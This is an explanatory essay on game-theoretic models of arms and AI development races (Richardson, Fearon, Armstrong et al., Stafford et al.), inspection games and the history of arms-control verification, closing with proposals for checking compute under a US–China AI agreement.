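Fearon objects that Richardson's states react automatically and never decide whether to attack. The equation can therefore show how their reactions raise the level of arms, but not whether the states would be safe with less. In the example, an arms level of 1.5 might leave each state open to attack, in which case not all of the extra arms would be waste.

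### What it takes to deter an attack

*Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models the choices that Richardson left out. Two states repeatedly divide their resources between arms, which have no value in themselves, and the things they want. Each also decides whether to attack. In the peaceful equilibrium, each state holds just enough arms that the other would not gain by attacking. Powell shows that one set of peaceful equilibrium payoffs is better for both states than any other. Some arms spending remains even in that equilibrium, because a state that spent less would invite an attack.

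In Powell's model, nothing that states bought earlier carries over, which Fearon compares to deciding how many soldiers to employ each year. In Fearon's own 2011 model, weapons accumulate. A state can conquer its rival if it has at least m times as many weapons, so a higher m favours defence. If conquest is tempting enough and the states are patient, both build until neither could win by secretly adding one more weapon. Each then holds the smallest whole number of weapons above 1/(m − 1).

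If an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender to win, each state builds one and stops. If it needs one and a half times as many, each builds three, because four against three is not enough to win. If it needs only 1.1 times as many, each builds eleven. If any numerical advantage is enough, they never stop building. In a more general version of the model, some states go to war at the outset because building up to a stable level would cost more than it was worth.

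The model gives a reason to doubt that rivals can safely disarm completely. When both states have very few weapons, a small secret addition gives one of them a decisive advantage. With larger stocks, the same addition hardly matters. The stable level also depends on how much a state can build before its rival notices. Suppose a state needs one and a half times as many weapons as its rival to win. If it can add two units unseen, each side needs more than four units to be safe, but if it can add only one, each side needs more than two. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the number of weapons each side needs, although monitoring also has a cost.

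Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states also arm to get their way in disputes that they do not expect to fight over. They can agree to limit this competition for influence, but they cannot reduce their arms below the level that deters an attack. An agreement could therefore save part of the cost of vigilance, but the rest will remain until the states can trust or observe each other better.

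Fearon's 2011 model supports Jervis's view that an advantage for attack makes rivals worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that this view is only partly true. In their model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because deterring an attack then takes few resources. As attack becomes easier they do worse, but beyond a certain point they start to do better again. If AI moved the balance towards attack, the losses to both sides might not keep growing as attack became easier.

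All these models treat arms mainly as a way to deter or threaten rivals. They fit AI best where a state can use an AI system directly against its rival, as in hacking. An AI company cannot conquer its competitor, so the Tullock contest describes its position better. We cannot learn from the models how much AI companies and states actually spend because of each other.

### Paying in danger

Rivals can also compete by taking fewer precautions. This may save them money, but it raises the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

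Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

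The result depends on the number of teams and on what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Suppose two teams know nothing, and one lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now has a 10% chance of disaster, which reduces its chance of winning safely by 5 points. Lowering its safety therefore gains it nothing, and both teams take full precautions. With five teams, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by about 5 points. But the team would otherwise have won only a fifth of the time, so the added danger reduces its chance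 of winning safely by only 2 points, and every team takes more risk.

In this model, a close race is very dangerous when everyone's capability is known. At e = 1, the second team can overtake a leader whose safety level is higher than its lead. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

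Adding teams can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. The risk is also lower when every team's capability is public rather than known only to that team, provided that capability matters little and enmity is low, and reducing enmity never raises the risk.

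Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Companies that release competing models within hours of each other know far more, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table. Nobody knows what μ or e would be for a real company, so the percentages are not forecasts.

A more serious weakness is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) removes this assumption for a race between two states. It adds a decisiveness parameter, m, which works similarly to r in the Tullock contest. A state that is 0.1 ahead after its precautions are subtracted wins 52% of the time when m = 1 and 99% of the time when m = 50.

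This reverses one of the earlier paper's main conclusions in many cases. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and take fewer precautions. Unless the race is very decisive, the first effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, the loser's precautions can matter as well as the winner's. The more they matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state has less control over the risk and less reason to reduce it.

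The American atomic bomb project shows how ignorance can drive a race. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about Germany might have slowed the project, but not if it had shown that the Germans were only weeks behind.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would deploy a dangerous technology instead of waiting to understand it better, which neither of those models can show. In its model, two states acquire knowledge over time, at a speed that depends on luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has completely mastered the technology can deploy it without danger. A disaster is worse for both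 sides than losing the race.

Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a 29% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it still loses. If a disaster counts as −1, losing as −0.5 and winning as 0, the expected payoff from deploying is −0.11 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.41. This is better than a certain −0.5, so the laggard deploys. If its chance of winning were only 9%, the payoff would be −0.51 and it would wait. It would also wait if losing counted as only −0.2, because deploying at the original odds would then be worth −0.23.

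The odds of winning here are invented, but the 11% risk comes from an example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the same example, a state that has caught up can deploy an equally powerful system with a risk of only 1%, because it understands the system better. Catching up may therefore make a laggard safer. According to the paper, this happens when the two states are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly capable. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. A reckless laggard can also make the leader reckless, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

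In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a wider gap is always safer. Stafford and colleagues reach a different result because in their model a laggard can still win, and waiting makes the technology safer. Their findings hold under several changes to the model, including more than two racers and a technology that never becomes completely safe. However, Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how much the other knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this unlikely in a real race, and point out that the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme were both highly secret.

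These results complicate the lesson about preserving the lead. In the Tullock contest, an agreement that kept the odds at 75/25 would leave both sides better off. But if the follower regards coming second as almost as bad as a disaster, it still has a reason to gamble under an agreement that keeps it second. It may need enough compensation to make second place tolerable. Stafford and colleagues mention that other countries could help the follower catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. They think reducing the enmity between the two may work better, and in their model doing so never raises the risk.

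Safety research can backfire in the same model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader holds back too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. Research that reduced the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version when they had been holding it back, and the overall risk would rise. A much larger improvement would make everyone safer. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using the most powerful version already, so even a small improvement is more likely to help.

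Stafford and colleagues leave out the cost of effort and assume that knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the states do. In the Tullock contest, spending costs money but creates no danger. Neither model can show what would happen if rivals agreed to spend less on the race and used the time to make the technology safer, as Amodei hopes they would under pacing.

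## What it takes to watch a rival

Rivals who agree to relax still need to know whether the other side is keeping its word. Checking costs money and may expose secrets. Game theorists study the problem with the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to check and the other chooses whether to cheat. According to *Inspection games* (2002), a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, this research began with arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

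### The inspection game

Suppose A and B have agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, and A is the inspector. In each round A can check on B, for example by auditing a data centre, which lowers A's payoff by m = 1. If B cheats and A does not check, B gains b = 4 and A loses d = 20. If B cheats and A checks, A stops the violation before it does any harm, and B incurs a penalty f = 12. These letters apply only to this game.

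| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A −1, B 0 | A −1, B −12 |
| A does not check | A 0, B 0 | A −20, B 4 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If A always checked, B would always comply, and A could save money by stopping. If A stopped, B would cheat, and A would have to start again. In equilibrium, A checks at random and B cheats at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

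If A checks with probability q, B can expect (1 − q)b − qf from cheating. This is zero when

q = b / (b + f) = 4/16 = 25%.

If B cheats with probability p, A loses pd on average by not checking and pays m by checking. The two are equal when

p = m / d = 1/20 = 5%.

Over 100 rounds, A spends 25 on checks. B cheats five times, and A misses 3.75 of these violations on average, which costs it 75. A's total cost is 100, or 1 per round. B gains 15 from the violations A misses and pays 15 in penalties for those it catches, so B breaks even and the pair's combined loss is 100. If B also had to inspect A, that loss would double.

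A cannot safely stop checking, even though 95% of its checks find nothing. Each check costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 1, because violations, though rare, are very damaging. If a government stopped monitoring because it found few violations, they would soon become common.

### Heavier penalties

In this model, a heavier penalty reduces how often A needs to check but not how often B cheats. If f rises from 12 to 28, A needs to check only 12.5% of the time to keep B from gaining by cheating. B still cheats 5% of the time, since that rate depends only on m and d. A spends half as much on checks but misses more violations, so its expected cost is still 1 per round.

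Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew attention to this result. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis called confusing the two situations the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and found examples in regulation and in economic sanctions between countries. Changing one player's payoffs changes only the other player's behaviour, so reducing B's cheating in the example requires changing A's payoffs. If a check cost 0.5 instead of 1, B would cheat 2.5% of the time and A's expected cost would halve.

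The result assumes that the inspector cuts back when penalties rise. If A kept checking 25% of the time after f rose to 28, B would lose by cheating and would stop. In *Crime and Punishment*, an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco objected that the players should meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook criticised the restriction to two players. Bianco's point matters more for AI rivals, because they deal with each other for years. An inspector that expects to meet the same rival again has a reason to keep checking, because doing so builds a reputation for vigilance.

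The evidence from human behaviour is mixed. As Tsebelis's argument predicts, many field studies have failed to find that heavier punishment reduces crime, Rauhut notes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). But laboratory research suggests that punishment does deter people, because they reason less strategically than the theory assumes.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy peers who are doing better. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. Very heavy penalties push crime so low in each cycle that chance can eliminate it, leaving no criminals for others to copy. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also work, through a different mechanism, and those in between work worst. This is a serious objection to Tsebelis's result for large populations,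 but not for two governments, because a government can think of cheating without having anyone to copy.

### Binding the inspector

A can do much better if it commits in advance to a rate of checking. Suppose it promises to check 26% of the time, and B believes it. B then expects 0.74 × 4 − 0.26 × 12 = −0.16 from cheating, so it complies. A loses 0.26 per round to checking and nothing to violations. As the rate falls toward 25%, A's loss approaches 0.25, a quarter of what it lost before.

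*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves that this holds for a broad class of such games and credits the mathematician Michael Maschler with essentially the same observation. A checks about as often as it did without the commitment, but gains because B no longer cheats. Heavier penalties also become useful. With f = 28, A can deter B by checking slightly more than 12.5% of the time, at a cost of about 0.125.

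But the promise is hard to keep. Once B complies, every check finds nothing, and A could save money by skipping it. If B suspects that A will do so, the game returns to the earlier equilibrium. The inspector therefore needs a way to bind itself to the promise. In Maschler's version, it decides when to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the other side can verify. An agreement could also fix the frequency of inspections.

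Fixing the number of inspections is riskier. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. The other side complies while any remain and cheats at every opportunity after the last one. A yearly quota could therefore leave a rival free to cheat once the inspectors had used it up.

A also has to know roughly how much B stands to gain. If b were 5 instead of 4, A would need to check more than 29% of the time. If A checked only 26% of the time, B would cheat in every round, and A's expected cost would rise to about 15. Committing to check 40% of the time would cost A only 0.4 and would deter B for any b below 8. Since nobody knows how much a secret lead in AI would be worth, a committed inspector should check considerably more often than its best estimate of b requires.

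### Missed violations

Real inspections can miss violations, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a version in which checks do too. If a check has a 50% chance of catching a violation, A has to check twice as often (50% of the time) to make cheating unprofitable. B also cheats twice as often (10% of the time), because a less reliable check is worth less to A. A's expected cost doubles to 2, or to about 0.5 if A can commit.

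When λ is below 25%, B gains by cheating even if A checks every time. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a similar threshold for arms control treaties. A state complies if the chance of missing a violation is low enough, and the larger its gain from cheating compared with the penalty, the lower that chance must be. This threshold also limits Tsebelis's result, because raising f can reduce cheating. If λ is 20%, B always cheats when f is 12. If f rises to 20, constant checking would deter B, and it cheats only 25% of the time in equilibrium.

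Checks also work less well when the other side can see them coming. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that the fines from ticket inspections on public transport covered only about half the inspectors' cost. In Avenhaus's model of the system, the fines should have covered all of it. He suggests that one reason for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before their tickets can be checked.

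Avenhaus also analyses a treaty with a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one extra inspection during the year. Suppose both always detect cheating, and the gain from cheating grows with the time it goes undetected. If the state can see when the extra inspection happens, the inspector does best to hold it halfway through the year. The state can then cheat undetected for at most six months, so a penalty above half the gain from a full year of cheating will deter it. If the state cannot tell when the extra inspection happens, a penalty above about 37% of that gain is enough.

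Monitoring can deter cheating even if it would probably miss it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other country finds out in time, it resumes too and both get 1. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating worse on average than continuing to pause. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government whose main fear was a single violation would want much more monitoring.

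Even this much monitoring is expensive in Gan's example. At the start it costs each country about 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 that each gains from the pause. Both countries' computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than 6 after two years. The leader would then have to detect cheating faster, at a cost of about 1.8, which neither country would pay. The agreement can last about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot agree at all. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, but the example shows that monitoring a pause can become too expensive even if neither side breaks it.

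### False alarms

A check can also find a violation where there is none. Suppose this happens in 5% of A's checks on a compliant B, and A punishes B every time. Complying is then less attractive to B, so A has to check 26% of the time instead of 25%. If each false alarm also lowers A's payoff by 10, perhaps because it damages relations, A has less reason to check, and B cheats about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

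In Avenhaus's arms control model, inspections cost nothing, so without false alarms the inspector can check all the time, and the state complies if detection is likely enough. But false alarms hurt both sides, so the inspector would rather not check a state that it expects to comply. The state could then cheat, so full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. The inspector can restore it by credibly announcing how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so the inspector does best to make it just sensitive enough to deter the state.

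Rival companies or states may have no court that can fine a cheater. The penalty for cheating is often that the other side resumes the race, so a false alarm can restart a race that nobody wanted. Suppose A is 95% sure that B is complying, and uses a test that catches every violation but also gives a false alarm 5% of the time when B is complying. After an alarm, A can be only 49% sure that B is complying. In the trust dilemma with a threshold of 80%, A should then become vigilant again. If the alarm was false, B sees A break an agreement that B has kept, and has good reason to become vigilant too.

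Commitment does not remove this danger. If A's checks deter B completely, every alarm is false. But A cannot ignore alarms for that reason, because B could then cheat without being punished. To keep the agreement working, A has to be willing to punish a rival that is probably innocent.

The risk of a false finding also builds up over time. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but acknowledges that false ones could make agreement harder. If there were a 1% chance of a false finding in each month of the 36-month pause in Gan's example, the chance of at least one during the pause would be about 30%.

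A could repeat the check before responding, which would clear B if the first result was a chance error. But repeating it would use up time that A needs if the alarm is real. In Gan's example, responding one month late shortens the time the agreement can last from about 19 months to 15, and responding two months late shortens it to 11.

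## Why inspections were hard to agree in arms control

In the inspection game, B loses nothing by letting A inspect it as long as B is complying. Real governments have refused inspections even when they had no forbidden weapons to hide, because the access that would prove their compliance would also reveal secrets a rival could use. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main reason states keep arming when an agreement would leave both sides better off.

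### The transparency-security trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, divide something they both want, year after year. B can try to arm, which costs money and may fail, but success would let it demand a larger share. A can respond by attacking or by arming too, and the model treats both responses as a costly conflict. Instead, they can agree that B stays unarmed and A gives it a larger share than it would otherwise get. A always learns something about B from spies and satellites. B can let A learn more by admitting inspectors, but what they find may also help A in a conflict.

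Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B divide 1 each year and that each year is worth 0.9 times the year before, for a total value of 10. Trying to arm costs B 0.1 a year and has a 10% chance of success each year. In a conflict, A could expect 5 and B 3 if B is unarmed, but B could expect 6 if armed. Without a deal, B tries to arm because spending 0.1 brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27. B will spend about 0.53 on average before it succeeds, which a deal would save. A can therefore offer B a reward of up to 0.53 for staying unarmed, and withdraw it if it catches B trying to arm. This is enough to deter B if A has at least a 29% chance of catching it in any year.

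If spies and satellites give A that 29%, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in. If their findings raised what A could expect from a conflict from 5 to 6, A would still do better by keeping the deal. If they raised it to 7, A would want to use what it had learned. No division of the 10 would then satisfy both sides, since B could expel the inspectors and start arming. The limit in this example is about 6.8. Agreement is impossible when any inspection thorough enough to catch B would also raise what A could expect from a conflict above the limit.

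If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, A and B could always make a deal, however much B stood to gain by cheating. This would be true even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, since A would respond just as slowly without a deal. In Gan's example of an AI pause, however, the cost of monitoring was enough to end the agreement. Coe and Vaynman leave out this cost because they think it is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming.

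The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or easy to mistake for civilian goods, since inspectors have to look in more places. It also depends on what else inspectors would see there. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material without seeing much else. To check that nobody is turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases.

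### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how poorly equipped Britain was to do so.

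After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Saddam Hussein had another reason to obstruct them, because his Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. Anyone who investigated it for weapons would also learn how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The Americans were partly right to be suspicious, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

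In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and some American officials privately disliked the inspections almost as much. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. But they note in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had largely caught up, so better satellites may not be the whole explanation.

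Governments also have reasons to exaggerate their worries about verification. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a study from the Reagan years, warns that such worries may be a convenient excuse to avoid unwanted agreements. President Nixon told his SALT negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought Nixon must have known that the demand had little chance of being accepted. Coe and Vaynman accept that some American proposals were insincere, but argue that without the trade-off, the two sides could have adopted whatever monitoring the most suspicious faction wanted. Their argument works well for people who feared cheating, but not for people who wanted the weapons, because more monitoring would not have won them over.

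Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that governments must first be willing to bargain. Each wants the best terms for itself, and one that seems eager for arms control may have to make concessions elsewhere, for instance over Ukraine, to get it. The model also assumes that a state punishes cheating it discovers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually overlooks violations to protect the negotiating process. If so, better inspections would do little to deter cheating.

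### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. An earlier moratorium had held for nearly three years until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. Governments could detect tests in the atmosphere from far away. Underground tests were harder to detect because an explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does.

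William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that seismologists could not identify. He thought other intelligence might explain up to half of them. John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded these estimates in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster thought explosions might escape detection altogether below one kiloton in granite, or below ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. Inspectors could look for signs of an explosion at the site of a suspicious tremor, but they could not help if nobody had detected the test.

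Dean (1963) explains in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the Americans first wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 events a year, which would mean 12 inspections, while the Americans allowed for up to 100, which would mean 20. By late 1962 Arthur Dean, negotiating for the United States, had come down to between eight and ten. In February 1963 official policy was still ten, but Foster told McCone that he would accept six, and that month the United States asked for seven. Seismology had improved in the meantime, but the science did not require one inspection for every five events rather than one for every ten.

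A rough calculation shows why the choice between three and seven inspections could not be settled scientifically. Suppose that 22 natural tremors a year remained unexplained, and that inspectors chose at random which events to visit. If the Soviet Union added one secret test, three inspections would have a 13% chance of including it and seven would have a 30% chance. If it added six, the chance of visiting at least one would be 53% with three inspections and 86% with seven. Foster's staff likewise thought that the Soviet Union could probably get away with one test, or perhaps a few, but not with a meaningful series.

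In the inspection game, a 25% chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating under the lighter penalty, and a 12.5% chance was enough under the heavier one. By that standard, seven inspections would deter a single test under either penalty, but three would do so only under the heavier one. The right number therefore depended on what Moscow would gain from a secret test and what it would lose if caught. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article that draws lessons from arms control for AI, describes both seven and three as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

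The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not think inspections were necessary. He told President Kennedy in January 1963 that he was offering two or three a year only to reach an agreement. He seems to have believed that Dean had said the United States might accept between two and four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. If Khrushchev's belief was sincere, he thought he had met the American demand and now faced a higher one.

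Khrushchev also feared spying. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, spoke to him in July 1962 and reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes Thompson's view that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness". Britain had refused inspectors between the wars for a similar reason. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the inspectors' journey, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. But he admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a secret defence site.

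Khrushchev also wanted to agree on the number of inspections first and leave the procedures for later, while the Western governments wanted to know how inspections would work before they fixed a number. Dean thought a quota of three would in practice amount to one, because the United States would never dare to use its last inspection early in the year. In an April letter, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota covering several years (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A press report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), put the figure at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

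On July 15 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that he had suggested somebody could stay in the room and watch the cat. Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

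The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors. They signed the treaty on August 5. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

Even a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a complete ban. McCone objected that a ban would stop the United States from improving its weapons without guaranteeing that the Soviet Union would stop too, and that it would not bind France or China. More inspections would have addressed only his concern about the Soviet Union.

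### Treaties that let inspectors in

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time until its officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in return. Some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

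A factory at Votkinsk in Russia was a difficult case. It made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but the missile's first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner to stand at the factory gate and measure the second stage through the missile's closed canister. The United States could then check for banned missiles without learning much about the permitted ones. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

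Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. In 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, warned the Politburo that inspectors of conventional forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorder of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that inspections might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power. This makes Coe and Vaynman's theory harder to test, since the trade-off can become milder simply because new leaders judge it differently. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives political change a larger role. She argues that a state that is sure its rival will cheat signs nothing, but one that has become less sure may take the risk if it gets thorough inspections.

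The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's initial missile counts and the destruction of the missiles. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, but only at sites the other had declared, even if it suspected violations elsewhere. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and the United States relied on its own intelligence when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

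New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its front end, which the hosts could cover. They could use radiation detectors to check the hosts' claim that an object was non-nuclear. They could not study a warhead's design or count the warheads in storage.

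The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. Their combined quota for nine years was 324, so both used practically every inspection they were allowed. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. But Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and in 2023 it suspended its participation while promising to stay within the limits. The United States then withheld some of its own data.

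New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty to limit the two largest nuclear arsenals. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not restore inspections. Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension.

### What verification costs

The United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, in 1996 prices, according to an estimate that Coe and Vaynman cite. Verification cost far less. In 1990 the US Congressional Budget Office expected that verifying and complying with several pending arms treaties would cost the United States at most a few billion dollars to set up and some hundreds of millions a year. The American defence budget was then about $300 billion a year.

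The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its regular budget is somewhat more than €400 million a year, and less than half of that goes to inspections and related work. The organisation that prepares for a complete ban on nuclear tests spends about $130 million a year. Their combined annual budgets would cover less than three days of spending on American nuclear forces, which the Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $260 million a day.

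These comparisons make verification look cheaper than it is because they leave out most of the spy satellites and intelligence agencies that treaties such as SALT I relied on. Governments would pay for most of these without a treaty, so verification is cheap partly because states already watch each other. Inspections also have drawbacks that do not appear in budgets. Even after the Soviet biological weapons programme came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections of biological sites in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

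Spending on monitoring has solved much of the technical problem of 1963. The test ban organisation's network of more than 300 stations and laboratories detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, the first of which was probably smaller than a kiloton. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests and allow on-site inspections, but it has never come into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

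### When verification replaced vigilance

Most of these agreements reduced one kind of vigilance while others continued or grew. The naval treaties cut spending on large warships, but the great powers kept competing in aircraft and armies. After SALT I limited launchers, both superpowers fitted more warheads to each missile. The INF Treaty did more because it removed a whole class of missiles, so neither side had to keep building them to match the other, though both kept missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft.

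New START added inspections to the monitoring both countries already did, and neither gave up its satellites in exchange. The inspections reduced how much each side had to guess about the other's weapons. Thompson had tried to persuade Khrushchev of this benefit in 1962, telling him that Soviet secrecy led the American military to prepare for threats that might not exist. An American Minuteman III missile, for example, now carries one warhead but has room for three, and satellite images can't show how many are loaded. Under New START, a Russian inspector could go to the base and count them, but without inspections cautious Russian planners have to allow for three.

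## What could be checked under an agreement to limit AI

An inspector at a missile base can count warheads, but training an AI model leaves few physical traces apart from the chips, the electricity they use and the records of what they did. Most plans for checking an AI agreement therefore concentrate on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models.

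Daley describes a fairly simple agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began, and let the other monitor it. Each would also require its AI companies, cloud providers and data centre operators to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask to visit a site if the two did not match.

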